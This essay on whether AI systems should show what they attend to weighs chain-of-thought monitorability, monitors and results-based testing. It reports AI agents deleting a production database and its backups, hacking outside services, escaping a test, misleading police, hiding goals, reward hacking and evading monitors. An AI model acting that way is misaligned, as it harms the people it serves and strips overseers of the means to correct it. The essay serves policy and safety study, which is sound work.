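# Should AI systems be required to show that they are attending to the right things?

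## The shoulder check and the signals an AI system can give

Developers, customers and regulators who oversee AI systems usually cannot directly observe what a system is taking into account when it acts. They rely on attention signals, which are anything they can observe and treat as evidence of what the system is considering, such as a written train of reasoning or a log of the files an agent opened. People working in AI safety and regulation disagree about whether anyone should require such signals, and in what form. Driving examiners face a similar problem.

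### What a head turn is evidence of

Before a learner pulls away from the kerb, the examiner needs to know whether the learner has taken the blind spot into account. The New Zealand learner site Drive describes blind spots as the big areas around a car that a driver cannot see by looking forward or in the mirrors. The examiner cannot see the learner notice a cyclist there, but can see the learner's head turn. California DMV's *Driving Test Criteria* therefore mention "head and/or eye movement" as a possible indication that the examiner can use.

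The movement and the noticing can come apart in either direction. Some learners turn their heads out of drilled habit and register nothing. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the test in Britain, and DVSA's *Finding and recording faults on the digital test report* includes faults of just this kind, such as "using the mirrors but not reacting to the information". Another is looking both ways at a junction and pulling out into someone's path regardless. Conversely, a learner who caught the cyclist in the corner of an eye a moment earlier may know exactly what is there and give the examiner very little to see. (How well head and eye movements track what drivers notice is a question for research on drivers, which has a later section to itself.)

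Examiners deal with this partly by grading the observation itself. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, a blind-spot check made after the car has started moving, with no risk to anyone, is a driving fault, and a candidate can pass with fifteen of those. Failing to take any observation at all is a serious fault, and one serious fault fails the test even if nobody was in the way. Actual danger falls under a separate category, the dangerous fault. Examiners also grade the driver's reaction. In California DMV's *Driving Performance Evaluation (DPE) Scoring Criteria*, a "traffic check" means both observing traffic and reacting to it properly.

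Learners know what the examiner is looking for, and some exaggerate their head movements. After a webinar for about 750 instructors and trainees in November 2024, the DVSA explained in *Explaining more about the top 10 driving test faults* (2024) that pupils need not do this, because examiners know how to spot proper observation. The agency also warned that exaggerating could use up the attention it is supposed to demonstrate, since a pupil busy doing it "might forget to pay attention to something more important". A signal is performative when someone produces it because it is expected and it does not reflect the underlying cognition.

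A great strength of the shoulder check as a signal is that drivers need to turn their heads to see into the blind spot. A rule that makes learners do this therefore improves what they know as well as what the examiner knows. Many AI signals do not give the system information in this way.

### Four signals from one agent

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands as well as write text) to remove duplicate customer records from a live database. Company policy is to confirm that a recent backup exists before deleting anything. The overseer wants to know whether the agent took into account both that the database is live, rather than a test copy, and whether a recent backup exists.

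Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to account for itself, it replied with the sentence that Tom's Guide used as a headline, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. This reply is weak evidence about the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to an angry customer, and could have generated it whether or not it was true.

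One signal an overseer could have had, at the time or before, is a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. It marks the parts of an input that, by some calculation, influenced the model's output. Here it would shade the words of the agent's instructions, and the overseer would look for colour on the line that identifies the database as live. Often only someone with access to the model's internals can run the software that produces a heatmap, using methods that a later section explains. But anybody can look at the result, which is much of its appeal.

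Some heatmaps plot attention weights, which are easy to mistake for attention in the ordinary sense. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Inside each layer, the network scores the current token against the tokens before it, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and uses these numbers, the attention weights, to blend information from the earlier positions. A person who attends to a warning notices it and can act on it, but a large weight on the token "live" means only that one of the many components in a layer drew heavily on that position. The weights must add up to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and by the later layers the position under "live" also carries information from other words. So the weight could be high in a run where the agent treats the database as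 a test copy, and low in a run where it does not.

The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers. In the database case, it might include a line such as "this is production, so check for a backup first". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use this text as working memory. On those tasks, writing the text is part of the reasoning, just as turning the head is part of checking the blind spot. Deleting some rows may not be hard enough to require it. The developer can read the chain of thought, and so can any monitor the developer installs. A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads a system's reasoning or actions and flags problems. Users may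 see less. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 post from the Social Science Research Council, says that users of OpenAI's o3 model tend to see only a sanitised summary.

The software around the model (the program that passes its commands along, or the database server) records what the agent opened and searched. The company that deployed the agent can keep and read this record without the developer's help. Monitors commonly read it too; *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AI monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. This record is the signal most like the shoulder check, because the logged query for the date of the last backup is also how the model got the date. It has the same weakness, since an agent can fetch the date, find that the backup is three months old, and delete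 the rows anyway.

Finally, researchers can measure the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They can train a probe, a small classifier, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the model is representing the database as live. This requires access to the inside of the model, which in practice only the developer and people it lets in can have. Even invited outsiders may not get that access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they had about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Probes and heatmaps also play no part in the agent's work, so it would delete the same rows with both switched off.

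### Legible, complete, faithful, monitorable

People want several different things from these signals, and the terms for them overlap. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them, legibility and coverage, and scores each independently from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the signal, and coverage is whether the written reasoning contains everything a reader would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought in a language other than the user's gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage if an expert who translates it finds every step there. The scores moved separately when the researchers deliberately damaged good chains. Ciphers and invented languages cut legibility to half the maximum or less, while removing paragraphs lowered coverage but often left the remaining text perfectly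 readable.

A signal is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Coverage does not guarantee faithfulness, because a chain of thought can give a complete argument for a deletion that the model reached through a different process. Emmons and colleagues do not try to measure faithfulness directly because, they argue, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check the text against it.

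Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is misbehaving. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes actions and outputs in that evidence. A company can raise monitorability by buying a better monitor, without changing the agent, so monitorability is not strictly a property of the text, or even of the model.

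Any of the four can turn up without the others. Take four versions of the chain of thought from the database job:

1. Legible only. The chain reads, "The customer table needs tidying. I will follow company procedure." Anyone can follow that. It skips every step between the task and the command, it had no bearing on the command, and a monitor can do nothing with it.
2. Coverage only. The chain derives, step by step, which rows to delete, but in a shorthand that neither the staff nor their monitor can decode. The agent actually took its command from an old script.
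3. Faithful only. The chain is two odd symbols long. The choice of command did depend on them, and with different symbols the agent would have run something else. No reader could make sense of them or rebuild the reasoning from them.
4. Monitorable only. The chain is mostly garble, leaves out most of the steps, and gives a reason for the deletion that played no part in it. But the name of the payroll table keeps appearing, on a job that concerns customer records, and the monitor stops the run.

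A chain of thought is most dangerous when it is legible and has excellent coverage but is not faithful. For example, an overseer could read a clear account of a backup check and approve a deletion, even though the system's decision to delete did not depend on anything in that account.

### What "required" could mean

"Required" covers at least three different demands, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

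A rule could require developers to report how readable their systems are. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish the results of monitorability evaluations in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, once credible evaluations exist. Redwood Research proposes that third parties verify reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly the amount of step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down, and that the reports include unreleased models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, covers the debate over an OpenAI model that seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text, and notes that under the EU's code of practice such reports are filed with the AI Office. A rule that only required reporting would make developers document a shift away from visible reasoning, but they could still release the model.

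A different rule would tell developers not to make their systems less readable. It would apply to training and network design, and the company with the database would never see it operate. Such a rule matters more if readability is already slipping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, though it calls its two measures imperfect proxies. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the hard line that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. The industry takes a softer position in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which calls readable reasoning valuable and fragile but accepts that other considerations may override it. Its example is process supervision,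 which rewards a model for the reasoning steps themselves and might improve safety while making the chain harder to monitor.

The remaining demand is that a system display a signal as a condition of use. For example, an agent gets permission to delete only if its log has an entry for a backup check. A driving test makes the same kind of demand. Only this demand gives an overseer a signal in each case, but it probably also does the most to encourage acting for show. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing chains of thought to users, because visibility could push developers to train the text to "look safe". It is consistent to want every developer to report how readable its models are while opposing a rule that every agent show its reasoning before it may act.

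The question of whether AI systems should have to show that they are attending to the right things has drawn four main answers:

- Require the signals: a system that acts on people's behalf should have to show, in a form they can check, what it took into account.
- Protect the signals without rewarding them: developers should keep reasoning readable where it is readable now, and avoid training models on how that reasoning looks.
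- Judge results instead: overseers should test what a system does over enough cases, and not mind how it got there.
- Examine internal states instead: overseers should measure what the model computes, because whatever it displays may have come apart from that.

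## The case for requiring or protecting visible evidence

People who would require visible reasoning and people who would only protect it both assume that reasoning can reveal what a system was trying to do when its actions do not. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's bank account pays someone £4,000. The agent may have matched an invoice to an order, or it may have obeyed an instruction to send money that a fraudster had planted on a web page (a prompt injection attack). The bank's record of the date, amount and recipient would look the same in either case. Korbak and colleagues report that when a model falls for such an attack, its chain of thought often shows this, and give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

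A patient investigator might reach the same conclusion from the agent's browsing log, but the log could list hundreds of pages. The chain of thought connects one of them to the payment.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, as it worked as an agent on coding tasks. The monitor looked for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. The researchers found that monitoring the agent's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini. That is encouraging for the oversight of systems more capable than their monitors, though o3-mini is now an old model and its successors' chains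 of thought are harder to read.

A model's reasoning can also be informative when nothing has gone wrong. Korbak and colleagues point to cases where models pretended to have desirable goals while pursuing others, and their chains of thought often reflected this. A developer who reads such a chain learns about the goal before the model has acted on it. Developers also use chains of thought to check their own tests. A model may pass because it remembers the answer from its training data, or behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, and an overseer who sees only the result would record a pass.

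### What accountability needs

The case for a requirement begins with accountability when something goes wrong. O'Keefe and Winter take a hard line on scrutability because they believe that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their November 2026 article opens with that year's incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and earlier, in May, other OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and gave a police force false information. Google's Gemini escaped from a test that another organisation was running and hacked several companies. O'Keefe and Winter describe these events in the language of criminal law, writing that the Hugging Face agents ran a "conspiracy" and that AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026.

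A criminal conviction generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, such as intent, because society mostly reserves punishment for people who broke the law deliberately, according to a Just Security article on criminal liability and generative AI. Prosecutors rarely have direct access to a defendant's intentions, so they rely on messages, notes and what the person did before and after. For an AI agent, the chain of thought is the closest thing to a diary written at the time. Without it, investigators have only the act and any explanation the model generates afterward when asked, as the PocketOS agent did.

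It is debatable whether an AI agent can have a culpable mental state. Most of the argument holds even if it cannot, because the responsibility of the people around the agent also depends on why it acted. Suppose a company's agent wipes a supplier's server. If it was following an employee's instruction, the employee may be responsible. If it mistook the server for one of the company's own, whoever set up its permissions may be responsible. If it decided on its own to break in, as a quick way to finish a task, the developer may bear the most responsibility. The log could contain the same commands in all three cases.

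Kolt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. Agents know more than their clients about what they are doing (information asymmetry), have discretion over how to do it, and may not be loyal. Clients usually respond by designing incentives, watching the agent's work and enforcing the contract. Kolt argues that these remedies might not work on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission motivates an estate agent who wants money, but it is unclear what would similarly motivate a language model. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, which should support principles including visibility and liability. Visibility probably has to come first, since a court that cannot find out what an agent did, or why,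 will struggle to assign liability fairly.

Under some laws, whether a decision is legal depends on the reason for it. *Law-Following AI* argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be designed to comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, among other requirements. An agent that handles benefit claims might refuse a claim because the form is incomplete, or because of the applicant's religion, and send the same letter either way. Tests over thousands of claims could expose a pattern of discrimination, but the applicant could not learn from them whether she had been discriminated against.

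Public law has long required officials to give reasons for their decisions. A person who knows why an authority refused her can contest the reason, and a court can check whether it was lawful. But this duty has gaps. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* lists limited requirements to give reasons among the existing accountability problems of national security agencies. It argues that AI tools make legal compliance even harder because they shift power from an agency's lawyers to engineers.

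The duty to give reasons does not transfer easily to AI, however. An official who writes a statement of reasons may well leave out the embarrassing parts, but the statement is still worth having because a named person is responsible for it. A court can question that person, and an employer can dismiss them if the reasons turn out to be a pretext. A language model can generate an equally good statement without facing these consequences. If a government only required AI systems to output reasons, it could get many accounts that are clear and complete but do not reflect how the systems reached their decisions. The duty would have to fall on the department that uses the system, and the department would need some evidence that the stated reasons were the real ones.

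So accountability creates two competing demands. An investigator wants a record that the system did not compose for investigators, while the benefit applicant wants an explanation written for her. O'Keefe and Winter's thesis fits the investigator's demand better, because it limits how developers may build their systems and does not, on its face, require any agent to display anything. People who want to protect visible reasoning can accept such a limit, but they fear a display requirement.

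### Why ungraded reasoning is informative

The main statement of the protective view is a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose endorsers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. In the subtitle, Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Both its newness and its fragility depend on how developers train reasoning models.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the final answer, and an algorithm makes the text that led to high scores more likely. The score depends only on the answer, so training does not reward the reasoning for sounding honest or harmless. Reasoning persists if it helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. It may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. This was not true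 of earlier chatbots that users prompted to "think step by step", because their reasoning was part of the output that developers had trained to look good.

School exams work similarly. If the examiner marks only the answer sheet, a candidate's rough paper is a fairly reliable record of how they got there. Once the school announces that tidy rough work earns marks, candidates will start to produce it, some of it after finding the answer by other means.

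Grading the shoulder check does not ruin it, because learner drivers who turn their heads only for the marks still see the blind spot. But a model graded on its chain of thought can learn to write "I have confirmed the backup" because graders like that sentence, without having checked the backup.

The opportunity also depends on the transformer's architecture. A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can use what earlier layers computed, but results from near the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it in on the next pass. As a rough illustration, if each layer of an 80-layer model can perform one step of an argument, the model can manage 80 dependent steps before it has to write something down. A problem that needs 1,000 such steps must then go through the written text at least twelve times.

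This is why the chain of thought has to serve as working memory on hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues add that humans can by default understand it, and they call the two claims together the externalised reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on models continuing to use words as people do. They tend to, because they learn language from human text, but nothing prevents a token from coming to mean something else. The property also doesn't guarantee that the model will write down the incriminating step. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model might write out only the innocent parts of a hard task and do the rest in its activations.

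On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write anything, so monitors depend on its tendency to think out loud anyway. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described readable reasoning as lucky and added that models struggle to keep information out of it even when instructed to. OpenAI's newer models have become considerably better at keeping information out, as a later section describes.

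### From display to grading

OpenAI designed o1-preview, its first reasoning product, to hide the chain of thought from users. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the aim was to protect the reasoning from "supervision pressure in the long term". Since then the company has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning process. Pachocki adds in a footnote that OpenAI also wanted to prevent distillation, in which competitors train their own models on its outputs, but he says that monitorability was the bigger priority. That may well be so, but hiding the reasoning also suits OpenAI commercially, and it keeps the evidence from customers and independent researchers as well as from competitors.

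Showing users a model's reasoning is risky because it can lead the developer to train the reasoning itself. Users will find some of it offensive, alarming or legally awkward, and some of them will complain or post screenshots. The developer then has a strong motive to stop the complaints by training the text, which is why Korbak and colleagues would not recommend showing it. They also describe a less obvious route, in which the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning. What they read will affect their ratings, and the developer will use those ratings to train an automatic grader. The grader will then pass the raters' preferences about reasoning on to the model, even though it is never shown a chain of thought.

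The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a firmer conclusion from the same worry. It advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also refrains from recommending that developers publish them, for fear that public reaction would push them to sanitise the text.

This is a good argument against a rule that every agent must show its reasoning to whoever it serves. It is much weaker against letting auditors or regulators read the reasoning confidentially, since their reactions need not reach the training process. Some pressure could still reach it. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer who uses the chain of thought to find and fix exploitable flaws in its training tasks may, over several training runs, end up selecting for models whose reasoning does not reveal that they are exploiting such flaws. How much pressure it takes to do real damage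 is an empirical question, and the relevant experiments are discussed later.

The argument also applies to the benefit applicant. If her explanation has to be the chain of thought itself, someone will soon train models to write chains of thought that satisfy applicants and their lawyers. It would be safer to leave the chain of thought untrained and have the department produce a separate explanation, which an auditor could compare with the original. She would then rely on the auditor, and no one in the protective camp has a way to show her the evidence directly without putting it at risk.

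### What protection asks of developers

Leaving the reasoning alone is not enough to preserve it. Korbak and colleagues list four ways in which developers could lose it, and grading is involved in only two of them:

- **Drift.** Outcome-based training rewards whatever text helps, and helpful text need not be readable. Earlier experiments suggest that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from legible English, and developers are putting more and more computing power into training of this kind.
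- **Direct grading.** A developer might reward reasoning for being short, inoffensive or in a particular style, or for consisting of valid steps.
- **Spillover.** The same weights generally produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can change the reasoning too.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental designs let a model carry out long chains of reasoning in its activations, without putting any of it into words.

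Drift complicates this camp's position. Leaving reasoning ungraded avoids rewarding text that misleads readers, but it also leaves intelligible text unrewarded. Even a developer that carefully avoids grading could end up with reasoning that nobody can follow.

The paper therefore asks developers to measure monitorability and act on the results. If the scores fall during training, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. A developer that adopts an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor should explain the decision in the system card. The paper also says that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning steps dramatically improved a model's alignment. It warns that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their present form could shut out better safety methods.

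*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a metric and a broad suite of evaluations to track whether monitorability survives changes in training methods, data and scale. But nobody has settled what level of monitorability is sufficient for safety in a given domain, a gap Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Without that level, it is hard to write a standard.

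The Frontier Model Forum's norms follow the paper closely. Under them, developers should publish evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. For example, they might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable if it also makes the reasoning much less legible. The Forum adds an expiry condition to its norm on architecture, under which developers should prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Both this norm and the one against making reasoning look nice begin with "all else equal", which leaves developers a great deal of discretion. All else is not equal when a competitor has just released a better model with a less readable design, and that is when a norm would need to constrain developers. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by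 Delaney, Guest and Araujo, looks at what policymakers could do about this.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The norms were tested in this way in September 2026. In the week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, a design that passes the same text through some of the layers repeatedly, so the model does more reasoning without writing it down. In the illustration above, sending the text through 40 of the 80 layers one extra time allows 120 steps per pass, and the 1,000-step problem needs only eight trips through the written text. With 23 extra loops, the whole problem fits into a single pass and the model need not write down any of it. The Information said the limitation was not necessarily significant in Astra itself, but described more worry, inside OpenAI and across the industry, about developers who might take the technique much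 further.

Outside researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of the 2025 paper, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited, but he mainly feared that scaling it up would be the natural next step and would very likely make chains of thought useless to overseers.

Pachocki, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied within hours. He said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means roughly the longest chain of dependent steps a model can carry out between one written token and the next, so Astra would be much closer to the single extra loop than to the 23. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Axios' *AI models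 are becoming unknowable* also reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. The company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this.

Pachocki's reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but after the reply he described the change as only a minor increase in hidden depth. Outsiders could not check the figure, though, so they were relying on the word of the company whose conduct was in question.

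The reply also did not address a larger problem. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported that the model's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessors' had, and that Astra was better at evading monitors. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They have also become much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. And their reasoning is increasingly mixed up with messages to people, other AIs and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.

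Recurrent depth is not on that list. If Pachocki is right, a ban on recurrent designs would not have prevented most of the decline, and even the most carefully drafted rule about architecture would protect only against a danger that has not yet appeared. If he is wrong, and a change in design or training explains much of the drop, developers could reverse that change and a rule could require them to. OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to find out which is true.

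Of these causes, the mixing of reasoning with messages bears most directly on a display requirement. An agent that talks to customers as it works already shows them part of its reasoning, and OpenAI grades those messages because it has to. A legal duty to display reasoning would extend both the display and the grading to the reasoning that developers still try to leave ungraded.

### Calls for a shared limit

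Several people in the debate wanted AI laboratories to coordinate on keeping models monitorable. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to take on the job of establishing an industry-wide monitorability standard, which Kokotajlo thought would require careful technical specifications as well as political will. Tomek Korbak, who had by then moved from the AI Security Institute to OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trains a frontier-scale recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era. He said he would love the laboratories to coordinate on a commitment never to train one.

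A standard like Kokotajlo's could set a minimum level of monitorability and leave developers to decide how to reach it, while Korbak's commitment would rule out a class of models. Someone would have to set the threshold for that class, because a design can loop its layers once or a thousand times. Korbak's proposal is compatible with the 2025 paper's warning about firm commitments, because it would forbid models that nobody can monitor but would not require chains of thought to keep their present form.

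OpenAI has voluntarily made a partial commitment to protect monitoring. The Astra system card says that the company will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. The card does not say what the limit is, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had crossed it. According to Axios, Pachocki told reporters that the company had been talking to external organisations about "potential concrete standards". In his essay, he goes further and calls for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

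That puts a leading defender of ungraded reasoning quite close to O'Keefe and Winter. Both would require developers to meet a condition before advancing capabilities further, and neither relies on agents showing their reasoning to the people they serve. Requiring visible evidence and protecting it differ most when the rule is about what agents display, and very little when it is about how developers build their models.

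### Is readable reasoning too brittle to be a principle?

Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, called the effort to protect chains of thought worthwhile but said they were always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He therefore saw no sense in making their legibility a principle. He thought strategies that depend on it would eventually fail, and that attempts to make models legible to people should go far beyond it.

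Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is a poor reason to break something early if it is useful now and nobody has a long-term replacement. Achiam rejected this description of his view. He objected to getting everyone to coordinate around such a brittle technique, which he considered about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Shavit answered that researchers, many of them at OpenAI, had produced a literature on how to measure the technique's effectiveness and how far to rely on it.

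Shavit's argument is stronger than Achiam's on whether to keep readable reasoning for now. The measurements he mentioned worked in Astra's case, since OpenAI's evaluations detected the decline and the company published it. The Frontier Model Forum's norm on architecture is also explicitly temporary, so Achiam's objection to a permanent principle does not apply to it. Achiam is more convincing about dependence. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, in the same essay that reports the decline. OpenAI therefore needs a second method fairly soon, and an industry agreement about chains of thought would not provide one.

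Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Achiam. Although his own field is the most obvious source of a replacement for readable reasoning, he rejected the idea that interpretability makes such reasoning dispensable, and called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. He was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he was worried about a slippery slope towards a large number of loops. Pachocki's figure offers some protection against that only as long as everyone keeps measuring from GPT-4. If each new model is instead allowed to be twice as deep as the one before, depth could increase eightfold in three generations.

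## The case for judging results instead

The dispute over readable reasoning would matter much less if overseers could learn what they need from tests. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic program works can test it on patients and record the outcomes. Several writers on medical AI think this is the right way to decide whether to trust a program, and that asking what it took into account is at best a distraction.

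### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, in response to the view that doctors should not rely on a program unless it could justify its recommendations as a human specialist would. He replied that much of medicine does not meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. They are justified in prescribing these drugs because patients who take them do better.

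Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, until a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A found more lung cancer and more deaths among the high-risk people who took them. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, a blanket preference for models that people can understand will lead to avoidable deaths whenever those models are less accurate. He recommends that regulators approve each system only for the specific tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable.

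London also discusses a case that critics often use against this view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating matched the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit could have sent those patients home. London answers that the network correctly predicts who will die under standard practice, and that nobody should use it for anything else.

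That is a fair answer, but it depends on someone noticing that the two tasks are different. Tests on past records would not have revealed the difference, since the network did well on those. A trial in which the hospital admitted patients by score would have revealed it, but some patients would have died as a result. Anyone who could see that the network treated asthma as a sign of lower risk might have spotted the problem in an afternoon.

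In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend a similar policy for a different reason. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help a doctor decide about an individual patient. They therefore recommend rigorous validation, both on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Better explanation methods would weaken their argument. London's would largely still hold, because even a perfect account of what a model relies on would not show that using the model helps patients.

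More recent papers have restated the case. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that doctors may trust a model too much when its explanation matches what they already believe, and wrongly dismiss it when the explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients so that they knew the true causes of disease. They trained a model to predict kidney disease and applied SHAP, a common method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The model predicted well on another 100,000 simulated patients. According to SHAP, an insulin prescription was the strongest sign of disease, older patients were at lower risk, and smoking hardly mattered. In the simulation, insulin had no effect on the kidneys, age raised the risk, and smoking caused disease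 by raising blood pressure. The explanation described the model reasonably well, but a patient who took it as medical advice might have stopped taking insulin.

This is a good warning for doctors and patients. It is a weaker objection to attention signals, because an overseer wants to know what the system takes into account, and "mainly insulin prescriptions" is a correct answer. That answer is also useful, because the model will probably do worse at a hospital that treats diabetes differently.

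*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects that the whole argument assumes a false choice between evaluation and explanation. It argues that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that a hospital can then decide separately whether it also needs an explanation. This seems right for a program that a hospital has already bought. Developers can still face a trade-off between the two, either because the more understandable model is less accurate or because training a model to give good explanations changes how useful those explanations are.

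### Breast screening and driverless cars

Some of the best recent evidence for judging by results comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

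The headline figures give the cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found then or before the next round. That share goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of the extra ones would never have harmed anybody. The trial's primary measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 82 of these with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily explain the gap, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial did establish what it set out to show, that AI support was not more than 20% worse on this measure.

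The software showed very little about how it reached its conclusions. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and for scores of 8 and above it also marked suspicious findings on the image. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

These marks are a kind of attention signal, since they show radiologists where the software found something. But nobody had to establish that they reflected what produced the score. The trial tested the scores, marks and radiologists together, so its result holds even if the marks are a poor guide to how the software works. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether radiologists would do just as well without the marks.

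Waymo's driverless cars also have a strong record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi could reasonably go by that figure without knowing what the car attends to.

In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating in the cities.

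None of these events would appear in a count of injury crashes, so no one could have foreseen them from the 82% figure. California was still judging results, in the sense that it responded to what the cars did on the road. It also did roughly what London recommends, which is to limit a system to the tasks where its record is good. Deciding when the cars may return is harder, because different faults might look the same from the roadside. A car that failed to detect the closure needs different work from one that detected the cones and planned a route past them.

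### How much a clean record proves

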